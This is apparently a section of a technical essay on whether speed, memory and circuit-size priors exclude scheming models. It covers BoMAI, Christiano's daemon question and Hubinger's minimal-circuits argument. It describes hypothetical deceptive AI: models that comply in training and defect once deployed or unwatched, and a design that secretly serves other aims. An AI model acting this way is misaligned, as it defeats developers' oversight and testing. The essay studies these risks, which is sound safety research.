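All these arguments rest on the hope that an existing penalty will exclude the unwanted programs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces a penalty designed for that purpose. Its learner, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximises reward only within the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so gaining power over the outside world cannot increase that reward.

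BoMAI has to learn this. It chooses its actions using the most probable of many models of the world. In one model, its reward is whatever the operator enters, and in another it is the number in a certain memory cell on the computer, which somebody could change after the operator leaves. Both models fit all the data as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, just as the direct and strategic programs fit the same training data. But a planner using the memory-cell model would have a reason to trick the operator into causing that change.

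Cohen and colleagues separate such models by the memory they use. Each model is a Turing machine with two work tapes. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the machine must predict observations and rewards using the other tape, which has ℓ cells. The model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each cell adds a penalty of log2(1/β) bits. That is one bit per cell when β = 1/2 and ten when β = 1/1,024. A model in which the outside world keeps changing during an episode needs extra cells to track the changes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen can compute those changes after the episode, when memory use carries no penalty.

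Unlike S_Kt, the prior doesn't penalise running time, and its penalty grows linearly with the number of cells used, without an upper limit. If a strategic program were 20 bits shorter than a direct one but needed one more cell, setting β below 2^(-20) would give the direct program more weight.

By the theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable model is always benign from some episode onwards. A model is benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that actions in the same episode caused. For the proof, let c to 1 be the prior odds of the true model against all models that need more memory, combined. The chance that such a model is the most probable one infinitely often is at most 1/c, and lowering β can make c arbitrarily large.

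The memory penalty excludes the dangerous models only if they need more memory than the true one, much as a speed penalty works against schemers only if scheming takes extra time. Cohen and colleagues assume that any model that predicts accurately enough and is not benign uses more memory than the true model, and they call this assumption Space Requirements.

In support, they report as a proof of concept that among reinforcement learning agents above the median on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. But the assumption is about two models of the same room, one of which also tracks some events outside, and their memory use could differ much less than it does between a small environment and a large one. The theorem does not give a value of β that is small enough, or the number of episodes it takes before the models are benign. A very small β also reduces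 the weight of the true model relative to cruder models that use less memory, which could delay learning. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the result again, and it still depends on an assumption about memory.

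## Circuit size and circuit depth

The two remaining measures apply to circuits, which have logic gates instead of instructions. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. Wires can carry a gate's output to any number of later gates, and they never form a loop.

A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. If all gates take the same time and each one works as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is the time the circuit takes on unlimited parallel hardware and size is the total work. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman describe two conventions in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, one that counts every gate and one that counts only gates with two inputs. The figures below follow the second, so NOT gates add nothing to size or depth.

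The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s. For two bits x and y, the parity is

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

This formula, known as XOR, uses three gates and has depth 2. Computing the parity of eight bits takes seven XOR blocks. A chain of blocks combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and so on. A tree of blocks combines the bits in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, and then the last two results.

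| Circuit | XOR blocks | Gates | Blocks on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Tree | 7 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

The smallest circuits that compute the parity of n bits have exactly 3(n-1) gates. Carmosino and colleagues show that all of these circuits consist of XOR blocks, some with their output reversed, joined in a binary tree. For eight bits in a fixed order, there are 429 such trees. The resulting circuits all have 21 gates, but their depths range from 6 to 14, so a measure of size alone does not distinguish them.

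### How circuits differ from programs

A program for parity is a short loop that works on strings of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. The eight-bit circuit cannot take a nine-bit string, and a circuit for a million bits needs 2,999,997 gates.

A circuit has no loops, so each use of a routine needs its own gates. A program that applies one routine to a thousand pieces of data contains the routine once, while the circuit contains a thousand copies. A circuit also can't skip work, so a routine that a program would run on one input in a million must be present in full, and all its gates count towards the circuit's size.

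One can turn any program that finishes within T steps into a circuit. The simplest way is to draw the machine's tape as a row of at most T cells, with a new row for each step. Each cell depends only on the three cells above it, so a small group of gates can compute it, and the whole grid takes about T^2 gates.

Most of that work is wasted, because a machine changes only the cell under its head at each step. But the circuit can skip the other cells only if the head's position doesn't depend on the input. In 1979, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer showed how to rewrite any program so that the head follows the same path on every input of a given length, which lengthens the run to about T log T steps. Each step then needs only a few gates, so the circuit needs about T log T gates in total. For T = 10^9, that is about 3 × 10^10 gates instead of 10^18, ignoring constant factors.

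When two programs are converted into circuits, the ratio of their gate counts is nearly the same as the ratio of their running times. A program that takes 1% more steps gives a circuit with about 1.05% more gates.

Circuit size is similarly linked to KT, the measure that adds a program's running time itself to its length. If a circuit of s gates computes a function, a program can contain a description of the circuit and evaluate it gate by gate to produce any requested value. The program's length and running time are both about s, up to logarithmic factors. Conversely, one can unroll a short program that quickly produces any requested value into a circuit of moderate size. Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, accordingly describe the two measures as polynomially related, meaning that each is at most some fixed power of the other. This relation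 is too loose to rank two programs whose complexities differ by 1%.

### Most functions need enormous circuits

A function that takes n bits and returns one bit has a truth table of 2^n entries, one for each input, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. In 1949, Claude Shannon showed that almost all of them need circuits with at least about 2^n/n gates, because there are far fewer smaller circuits than functions.

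The argument is a count of the bits needed to write a circuit down. For each gate, one bit states whether it is AND or OR, two bits state whether to reverse its inputs, and two addresses state where the inputs come from. There are s gates and n inputs, so a circuit takes about

s × (3 + 2 log2(s + n)) bits

For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Describing a circuit of 30,000 gates takes about 982,000 bits, so circuits of that size can compute at most about 2^982,000 of these functions, which is fewer than one in 2^66,000.

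The upper limit is of the same order. Every function on n bits has a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, which in effect stores the truth table. For a task with 20-bit inputs, a circuit of about 100,000 gates can store all the answers, so a calculation of 10^9 steps could never be the smallest solution under a size measure. For 180-bit inputs, the limit is about 10^52 gates and has no practical effect.

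*Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) shows that the class of problems with circuits of size α × 2^n/n, for any α between 0 and 1, has a "dimension" of exactly α. Dimension measures how much freedom the class leaves. A circuit with half the maximum number of gates can therefore hold about half as much information as a full truth table.

Shannon's argument shows that most functions are hard, but it doesn't identify one. For functions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, the best proved lower bound on circuit size is only about 5n gates, according to Carmosino and colleagues. Nobody has ruled out that every problem in NP has circuits whose size grows in proportion to n.

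Stronger bounds have recently appeared for circuits whose gates add and multiply numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day in November 2026 that such circuits for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, must grow faster than any polynomial. These results do not apply to circuits of AND and OR gates, so any claim about the size of the smallest circuit for a realistic task is a conjecture.

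### Gate counts as a prior

The circuit count behind Shannon's bound also gives a prior over circuits. If each circuit's description begins with its number of gates, no description is the beginning of another. Giving each circuit a weight of 2^(-the length of its description in bits) then makes the weights add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality.

The formula above wastes some bits, because it records the order in which the gates are listed, which makes no difference to the circuit. Without the order, the cost is

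about s × log2 s bits, plus a few bits per gate

*Musings on the Speed Prior* observes that a prior penalising circuit size needs no separate penalty on length, provided the weight falls quickly enough as size grows. A weight of 2^(-s) falls too slowly, because the number of circuits with s gates grows much faster than 2^s.

A circuit-size prior measures description length in a language without loops. The direct program is 10,020 bits long, and the program plus a short instruction to unroll it would specify its circuit. But the prior counts every gate separately, so if the program becomes a circuit of 10^9 gates, one for each step, the circuit's description is about 30 billion bits long.

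The strategic program becomes a circuit of 1.01 × 10^9 gates, 10^7 more than the direct circuit. At roughly 30 bits per gate, the extra gates add more than 300 million bits to its description length. This is about thirty times KT's penalty for the same reasoning, and it makes the odds in favour of the direct circuit over 2^300,000,000 to 1.

The strategic program's 20-bit advantage in length almost disappears in this setting, because a program's stored bits become fixed inputs to the circuit and using 20 more of them takes at most a few dozen gates. The strategic program would have a smaller circuit only if its strategic reasoning added fewer gates than that.

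These odds compare two particular circuits that give the same outputs in training. A cleverer strategic circuit could still be the smallest one that gives those outputs.

Such a heavy penalty on computation also rewards shortcuts. In Hubinger's bouncing spheres example, the shortcut checks 300 pairs of spheres instead of 4,950. If each check takes 1,000 gates and the same spheres stay neighbours throughout training, the shortcut saves 4.65 million gates, or about 100 million bits. Hubinger points out that a size prior would still generalise to collisions between neighbours at new positions, so it does better than a table of past collisions.

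Circuit size has no adjustable weight, but Hubinger sees no clear reason to think the balance it strikes is right for preventing deception, and no strong reason to think it is wrong.

### Lookup tables under each measure

Suppose again that each training example takes 200 bits, now split into a 180-bit input and a 20-bit answer. A circuit can store an example by testing whether the input matches it, which takes 179 AND gates, and then switching on the right answer bits, which takes at most 20 OR gates. A million examples therefore need at most about 200 million gates. The circuit can run all the tests in parallel in 8 levels and combine the million results in another 20, so its depth is 28.

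The next table compares this lookup table with the direct program. The direct circuit's depth of a million levels is another invented figure.

| Measure | One million examples | Ten million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | direct program, by 200 million bits | direct program, by 2 billion bits |
| S_Kt | the same, less about 19 bits | the same, less about 19 bits |
| KT | lookup table, by 800 million bits | direct program, by 1 billion bits |
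| Circuit size | lookup table, by 24 billion bits | direct circuit, by 32 billion bits |
| Circuit depth | lookup table, 28 levels against a million | lookup table, 32 levels against a million |

Under KT and circuit size, the lookup table scores worse than the direct program once there are more than about five million different examples, because the table grows with the data and the direct program does not. A table in which similar inputs share gates would need more examples before it scored worse. Under a depth measure, more data hardly worsens the table's score, because each doubling of the number of examples adds only one level.

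A more general defect of depth measures is that no function needs much depth. For any function with 180-bit inputs, a circuit can compare its input in parallel with every input whose answer is 1. These comparisons take 8 levels, and combining their results takes at most 180 more. A circuit with a million levels can therefore never be the shallowest one for such a function. The shallow circuit may need around 10^54 comparisons, but a depth measure does not count them.

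For the same reason, depth does not yield a useful prior by itself. A circuit of depth 30 with one output may have 30 gates or more than a billion, so depth is a poor guide to how many bits it takes to write the circuit down. If we give each function of 180 bits a weight of 2^(-depth), the weights of any two functions differ by a factor of at most 2^188. But there are 2^(2^180) functions, and nearly all of them have no pattern, so together they have nearly all the weight. A learner with this prior would fit its training data but do no better than chance on new inputs.

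A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that heavy penalties on depth do not always lead to lookup tables. For example, a single wire can report the last bit of the input, and a lookup table for the same task is deeper. The reply in the discussion is that realistic tasks need deeper circuits than this. That seems right for the tasks that matter here, since a system capable of strategic reasoning must be doing something harder than copying a bit.

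### Speed in physical space

The commenter mainly proposes measuring speed on hardware that could exist. In a real machine, gates take up space and signals take time to travel. His "realizable-speed" priors are based on a simple model of physics, for example one in which gates take constant time and space, a wire takes time and space in proportion to its length, and nothing overlaps. The circuit that produces an answer soonest under that model is the most probable.

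A signal that travels for time t can reach a volume proportional to t^3, so looking up one of N entries takes about N^(1/3) time instead of log N. If gates also produce heat, which must escape through the surface, the number of usable gates grows only as t^2, and the lookup takes about N^(1/2) time.

This discourages only very large lookup tables. If each gate takes up one unit of volume, the million-entry table has sides of about 600 units, and a signal crosses it long before the direct circuit finishes its million levels. The table becomes slower than the direct circuit at about 5 × 10^15 examples, or about five billion if heat sets the limit.

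Another participant asked how a realisable-speed prior differs from counting gates. The commenter answered that a size prior ignores wiring and prefers a slightly smaller circuit even if it is ten times deeper. A realisable-speed prior would usually prefer the shallower circuit. It would also favour two separate circuits of half the size over one tangled circuit, because their wires are shorter. He guessed that the realisable-speed prior would be better at dividing problems into parts, but he had not tested this.

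He also suggested not worrying much about constant factors, but whether a measure penalises scheming depends on them. A 1% increase in gates makes a compact block about 0.3% wider, so a measure that ignores constant factors can't distinguish the strategic circuit from the direct one.

### Reasoning beside the task or before it

Whether depth counts against strategic reasoning depends on where in the circuit the reasoning happens. The direct circuit has 10^9 gates in a million levels, or 1,000 gates per level on average. At the same average width, the extra 10^7 gates for strategic reasoning would take 10,000 levels.

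Suppose first that the strategic reasoning runs in parallel with the task. One part of the circuit does what the trainers want while another works out whether this is a good moment to defect, and a switch selects which answer to give. A switch for one output bit takes three gates and two levels. If both parts finish at the same time, the switch raises the total depth from 1,000,000 to 1,000,002. If the decision about defecting is ready earlier, the switch may fit off the longest path and add no depth.

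If the strategic program must work out what its trainers want before it can start the task, the depth is 1,010,000, and the strategic reasoning adds the full 1%. Carlsmith's estimate that scheming takes 0.1% of a network's computation counts sequential steps, so it assumes something like this arrangement.

With enough gates, the circuit can avoid even this extra depth. If the trainers could have any of 1,024 aims, the circuit can carry out the task for all of them at once and choose the right result when the reasoning is complete. Choosing among 1,024 results takes ten rounds of switches, or 20 levels. Engineers use the same method in fast adding circuits, which calculate the next digits both with and without a carry before the carry arrives. The circuit now has about 10^12 gates, but its depth is only 1,000,020.

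A schemer that reasons in parallel therefore receives almost no penalty under a depth measure, but a penalty of hundreds of millions of bits under a size measure. Combining the two measures would restore the penalty, but someone would have to choose how to weight a level of depth against a gate, so the combined measure would lose the advantage of having no adjustable parameters.

### Finding the smallest circuit

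A developer using circuit size directly would have to find the smallest circuit that fits the data. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide whether a function, given as its full truth table, has a circuit of at most s gates.

*On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) explains why MCSP belongs to NP. A proposed circuit can be checked by counting its gates and running it on all 2^n inputs. This takes time polynomial in the input length, because the truth table is itself 2^n bits long. Finding a circuit of size s by brute force means searching about 2^(s log s) candidates.

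Training data supplies only part of a truth table, so finding the smallest circuit that fits a partial table is closer to learning than finding the smallest circuit for a complete one. Carmosino and colleagues report that Shuichi Hirahara proved the partial version NP-hard under randomised reductions, which means a fast method for it would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. There is therefore probably no efficient procedure that finds the smallest circuit for every set of training data, although particular cases may be easy.

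No one has proved that MCSP is hard for complete truth tables. The main reason to expect it, given by Allender and colleagues, is that a fast algorithm for MCSP would mean that no secure one-way functions exist. It has been an open question since Levin's work in the 1970s whether MCSP is NP-complete, and so among the hardest problems in NP. A proof by the usual kind of reduction would also establish the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm that never errs.

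Recent work has come closer to proving that MCSP is NP-complete by adding assumptions. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, showed that a standard NP-complete problem reduces to MCSP if the reduction and the circuits can consult a shared random function. He considers this the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, studied the version that only asks whether a function's smallest circuit is small or much larger. They showed that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, this version can't be proved NP-complete by a reduction that also translates solutions between the two problems.

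Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, then proved a hardness result with a reduction that avoids this limit. Their result is for a version of the problem where the function is given as a source of labelled examples instead of a written table. It depends on one assumption from cryptography and another about the length of logical proofs.

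Ilango showed in 2020 that the minimum circuit size problem for partial tables is hard if the exponential time hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with three terms each, takes exponential time in the worst case. Carmosino and colleagues wanted to extend his method to complete tables. The extension needs a function whose smallest circuits are completely understood, and they showed that parity is too simple to serve. Their best remaining candidate is the multiplexer, which looks up one entry in a table, but its exact circuit size is unknown.

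On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof assistant Lean has verified a slightly weaker version of the result that still suffices for the refutation, and that the two computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Anthropic has also announced a refutation. If the claims stand, Ilango's 2020 theorem no longer counts as evidence that the partial problem is hard, but Hirahara's result does not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms are still slower than polynomial time, and as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains, they leave open whether every problem in NP has a fast solution.

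## Can the smallest circuit for a task be a strategic reasoner?

Counting gates gives the strategic circuit in the running example far less weight than the direct one, but some other strategic circuit might be smaller than every direct circuit for the same task. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether this can happen and guessed that it can't. One of his examples was the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to a given accuracy. Like Demski, he called this kind of strategic reasoner a "daemon".

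He didn't think the answer mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity as well as speed. He chose the question because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and he hoped that answering it would produce concepts useful for harder problems.

### The removal argument

If a circuit goes through some complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", Christiano argued, one could skip straight to "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to predict badly. Step by step, the argument is:

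1. A strategic circuit has gates that work out whether to do the task well, and gates that do the task.
2. On every input that counts, the answer is "yes".
3. If "yes" is wired in permanently, the rest of the circuit still does the task.
4. Wiring it in makes at least one gate unnecessary.
5. A smaller circuit for the task therefore exists, so the strategic circuit was not the smallest.

In the simplest case, this can be proved. Suppose a gate outputs 1 when the circuit decides to cooperate, and it outputs 1 on every input where the circuit's output matters. Replacing that gate with a constant 1 also makes any gate it fed unnecessary, because x AND 1 is x, and x OR 1 is 1. The new circuit has fewer gates and gives the same outputs on all those inputs, so no gate in a smallest circuit can have a constant output over them.

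As one commenter noticed, the argument applies to any motive, so it also implies removing the reasoning of a process that honestly tries to predict well. The argument also depends on counting gates. Strategic reasoning that runs in parallel with the task may add nothing to a circuit's depth, so removing it need not make the circuit shallower.

### Extracting the useful work

Christiano also put the intuition another way. If a daemon solves the problem, some of its gates must be doing the useful work, and those gates form a smaller circuit. The researcher Jessica Taylor had explored a version of this idea, mostly restating Christiano's own earlier comments, in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*

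Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilisation to get a design. The aliens may supply one that works but secretly serves their own aims. If the agent could see everything the aliens know, it could ignore their advice and choose the best design itself. The agent does worse only if the aliens know something it can't work out.

In her toy model, a design works if its hash, a scrambled version of the design, starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. The aliens know one working design that is treacherous and one that isn't, and they send the treacherous one. The agent checks that it works and accepts it, because finding another would take about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) attempts.

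A smallest circuit avoids this difficulty because nobody has to find the design. The honest design and the treacherous one can both be fixed outputs, which take no gates, so gate count gives no reason to prefer either. A circuit with no strategic reasoning can therefore still give an answer that serves somebody else's aims.

Another commenter gave the example of a program that looks for the shortest route through a list of cities by trying every route. A daemon that wanted the traveller to visit a particular city first could have the program try routes starting there before the others, so that it would choose one of them in a tie. Changing the order need not add any gates.

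Taylor later became less optimistic. In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, she argued that her earlier idea probably does not hold in full generality, and that maximally efficient agents will contain daemons and spend some of their resources controlling them.

### Gates that serve both purposes

Removing strategic reasoning from a circuit makes it smaller only if some of the gates used for that reasoning do nothing else the task needs. Sharing gates between functions helps keep a circuit small. One commenter described a task with two kinds of subproblem, A and B, where the limit on the total number of subproblems is lower than the sum of the limits for each kind.

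Suppose a task has two kinds of subproblem, A and B, and an input can require up to 100 of each but never more than 120 in total. If a specialised block takes 1,000 gates to solve one subproblem, a circuit with separate blocks for A and B needs 200 blocks, or 200,000 gates. If a general-purpose block that can solve either kind takes 1,500 gates, a circuit needs only 120 of them, or 180,000 gates. The smaller circuit uses general-purpose blocks, some of which are idle on many inputs.

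If idle blocks could also do strategic reasoning, removing that reasoning would save none of the gates in those blocks, because the task needs the blocks on other inputs. It would save only the gates that send the strategic question to a block and act on the answer. For example, a switch that chooses between complying and defecting keeps the same setting throughout training, so the proof above removes it. With shared blocks, the removal argument fails only if the task also needs all the gates that send the question and act on the answer.

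### Tangled and obfuscated circuits

A circuit could also hide its decision by spreading it over several wires, each of which varies from input to input. Suppose the circuit decides to do the task whenever the parity of three wires is 1, which it always is in training. Three gates can then calculate the last wire's value from the other two. If the original circuit had more than three gates that served only that wire, it wasn't the smallest.

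With k wires, the replacement takes 3(k-2) gates. Protecting ten million gates of strategic reasoning in this way would therefore take more than three million wires. Other ways of linking a decision to the task may take less circuitry.

Christiano's extreme case is a daemon hidden by cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how. The usual standard is indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

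The natural way to prove the removal argument is to give a procedure that turns any strategic circuit into a smaller one for the same task. Each use would remove at least one gate, so repeating it would eventually produce a circuit with no strategic reasoning. A fast procedure would strip the hidden reasoning out of an obfuscated circuit, which is the kind of thing obfuscation is meant to prevent. Christiano concluded that no efficient constructive argument exists, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

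As a commenter replied, the question is only whether the smaller circuit exists, so the procedure doesn't have to be efficient. For example, a circuit might output 1 if its input is a 200-bit password with a certain hash, and 0 otherwise. If no such password exists, the circuit always outputs 0, so the smallest equivalent circuit has no gates, even though it might take 2^200 attempts to discover this.

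Another commenter suggested that obfuscation makes circuits larger, so an obfuscated circuit would never be the smallest. The first part has some formal support. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient obfuscator must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. For a circuit of a billion gates, that is about 33 million extra gates, ignoring constant factors, which is three times the strategic circuit's overhead.

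But this limit applies only to efficient obfuscators. A slow one could replace every circuit with the smallest circuit for the same function, choosing the first in some fixed order if there were several. Any two circuits that computed the same function would then become the same circuit, so nobody could tell which one the obfuscator had started from. A smallest circuit can therefore be perfectly obfuscated. It may be very hard to understand, and its size alone does not show that it lacks strategic reasoning.

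In *Mutual Empowerment between Circuit Obfuscation and Circuit Minimization*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2023) find close connections between the two problems and argue that an algorithm for either would make the other more powerful.

### Tasks that contain an agent

Some tasks require strategic reasoning. One commenter proposed a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that later games will be different, so in the training games it imitates another player's strategy. It picks the strategy whose best response is most vulnerable to a counter-response. Anyone who relies on the circuit learns that best response, wins in training and loses later.

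The smallest accurate circuit would have to model this imitated player, including its search for a strategy that sets the trap. Wiring in "yes" would not remove that search, because the predictions depend on it. So a smallest circuit can contain an adversarial agent. But the agent is there because of the opponent, and any equally accurate predictor would face the same trap, however its developers selected it.

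Christiano said the question would need some assumption that the problem is "generic", to rule out tasks with agents built into them, though he did not expect to reach a fully clear definition of the term. A commenter agreed and gave a more direct example, a circuit that takes the description of any Turing machine and prints the first 10^100 stages of its run. If that machine simulates a person, even the smallest such circuit simulates the person.

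By 2021, he considered Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question, and that year he suggested a narrower one, whether the search for small circuits can itself produce deception or something else is always responsible. In Hubinger's paper, the smallest circuit runs a learning algorithm of its own.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

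Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly want things that used to lead to descendants, such as tasty food and friends. Dai suggested that the smallest circuit to match human reproductive success in ancestral conditions would also pursue such things directly, because working out what to eat from the goal of having many descendants would take extra computation. In a different environment, the circuit would keep pursuing them even if they no longer led to descendants.

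Christiano accepted the point and distinguished two kinds of daemon. Let X be what training rewards.

- An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to X in training, as wanting food led to having descendants.
- A downstream daemon pursues something that X leads to, such as its own survival, and works backwards to the conclusion that it should do X.

The strategic program is a downstream daemon. Christiano said his argument plausibly applies only to downstream daemons, because only they have to reason their way to X. An upstream daemon has no such reasoning step to remove, and making it aim at X itself could add gates. Another commenter guessed that goals account for almost none of a brain's size, so replacing them would barely shrink it. A penalty on circuit size may therefore favour upstream daemons.

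Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but much easier to deal with. Developers can test them in a wider range of situations and see where their goal differs from X. A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed, so ordinary tests may not reveal it.

Upstream and downstream daemons can be hard to separate. Christiano said that people often describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. For example, a system that wants something other than X might realise that its developers would change it if they found out, and start doing X to avoid that. In a small circuit, that realisation would have to come from machinery the circuit already uses to pursue its goal, because any gates used only for the realisation could be removed.

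### What counts as strategic reasoning in a circuit?

According to Christiano, the first and most serious difficulty is understanding what the question means. Gates are not labelled as reasoning about motives, and the same gate can be part of a plan on one input and do ordinary arithmetic on another.

One commenter suggested that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimisation than the task requires, but also gave a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose outputs are replaced by random ones 5% of the time. The smallest circuit that predicts well enough will not store the random outputs, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does. It would then count as a daemon because it leaves out the noise.

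One could instead call a circuit deceptive if it behaves badly on later inputs. This definition is easier to test, but it would include circuits that behave badly without any reasoning, such as one with the treacherous rocket design hard-coded. The removal argument does not rule out such circuits.

Christiano expected work on the problem to produce better concepts. He did not expect anyone to first define a daemon cleanly and then prove that a particular circuit lacks one. He would also have counted it as progress if someone found a convincing reason to worry about daemons and that reason clearly did not apply to smallest circuits.

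### Tasks that a circuit need only do well enough

The proof with the constant gate kept every output the same, but real tasks usually require only a passing score. Under one definition suggested in the discussion, each answer gets a score between -1 and 1, and a circuit solves the task if its average score over some distribution of inputs is at least 0.

This makes the removal argument stronger in one respect, because the argument no longer requires the strategic circuit to answer "yes" on every input. If the circuit defects on one input in a thousand and that loses points, wiring in "yes" both removes gates and raises the score.

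But a smallest circuit probably makes almost as many mistakes as the task allows, since it could otherwise have fewer gates. If the part that does the task relies slightly on the strategic part, removing the strategic part may lower the score just enough to fail. Fixing this would take extra gates, and the repaired circuit might be no smaller than the original.

A pass mark can also favour a circuit that reasons more than the task requires. In the noisy example, suppose there are a million possible inputs, so 50,000 have random outputs. Storing those exceptions in a lookup table, at about 200 gates each, would take up to ten million gates. With a pass mark of 95%, the circuit can leave out all the exceptions.

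Another commenter imagined predicting what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, where n can be anything up to k. An exact circuit could chain k simulators of a single step and use a switch to select the nth result. Without the switch, the circuit is smaller but always gives the conclusion he would reach after all k steps. If his early conclusions usually match his final one, the smaller circuit may be accurate enough to pass.

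### Why the argument fails for shortest programs

Replacing the strategic circuit's reasoning with the 20 bits it computes removes about ten million gates and adds at most a few dozen. If programs are judged by description length alone, the same change only makes the program 20 bits longer.

Hard-coding the answer "yes" would take only about one bit. But the program also needs a description of what doing the task well involves, which the strategic program works out by reasoning. Removing the reasoning means writing its result into the program, which takes 20 bits. This makes the program shorter only if the strategic reasoning had more than 20 bits of code that nothing else used. If it ran on planning code that the program needs anyway, there may be almost nothing to delete.

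Levin complexity's penalty of 0.014 bits for the extra steps barely changes this. Demski wrote in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* that it seems harder to argue that the speed prior is free of daemons than that smallest circuits are. The removal argument does carry over to KT, which adds one bit for every step. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* states the general hope that a sufficiently "sharp" speed prior might remove the extra thinking that deception needs.

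## When the learned program itself searches for programs

The removal argument assumes that a circuit has separate gates for strategic reasoning that could be deleted. A circuit might instead contain only a general search, which looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) when the circuit runs. The circuit then follows the policy it finds. If that policy reasons strategically, there are no separate strategic gates to delete, because the circuit needs the same gates whichever policy the search finds. Hubinger's answer to Christiano's question relies on circuits of this kind.

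In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans, policies or actions according to some objective. He expects training to produce such systems because search is a relatively simple procedure that generalises well. Researchers often call them mesa-optimisers because they optimise one level below the training process, and "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".

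For example, a system might have to classify a new image given a set of labelled ones, with different images and labels each time. A natural way to handle all such tasks is to train a small classifier on the labelled images and then run it.

### Joining many tasks into one

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. A policy's score is its expected total reward. Hubinger calls a policy deceptive on a task if a test for deceptive behaviour comes out positive in at least one of the task's states, but he does not specify the test.

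The argument has six steps:

1. Assume there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score works by searching for a policy and running it. Call this circuit the learner.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, the learner finds and runs a deceptive policy.
3. Join the tasks into one decision process that contains the states of all of them. Every state keeps its own actions and rewards, and no action leads from one task to another.
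4. Start the joint process by picking one of the tasks at random, with equal probabilities, and then a starting state for that task.
5. A circuit's score on the joint process is then the average of its scores on the separate tasks. Exactly the same circuits reach the required score as before, so the smallest of them is still the learner.
6. The joint process contains the states in which the learner is deceptive. The smallest circuit for this single task is therefore deceptive.

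Suppose there are three tasks and the required average score is 0.8. If the learner scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, it scores exactly 0.8 on the joint process. A smaller circuit that scored 0.8 on the joint process would also average 0.8 on the three tasks, which contradicts the first assumption.

The third task could be a maze. On AXRP, Hubinger gives the example of developers who reward a system for reaching the end of a maze, where they have placed a green arrow. The system learns to pursue the arrow. A deceptive version realises that training rewards reaching the end, so it goes there until its developers deploy it, then heads for green arrows wherever they are.

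Hubinger proves steps 3 to 6 and assumes steps 1 and 2. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, commented that the proof uses so little that it would work equally well if the test were for policies that turn left on their first move. It also does not use the assumption that the learner searches. The proof establishes that two open questions have the same answer: whether the smallest circuit for some set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for some single task can be deceptive.

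Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it. He replied that he included the details about search to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be much less confident in those assumptions in other settings. So the case against smallest circuits is only as strong as the claims that they sometimes search and that the search sometimes returns a deceptive policy.

### The fastest search does not return the fastest program

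The second claim depends on the difference between a fast search and a search for fast programs. A penalty on total computation counts both the time spent searching and the time spent running the program that the search finds. Searching for a faster program can take more time than that program saves.

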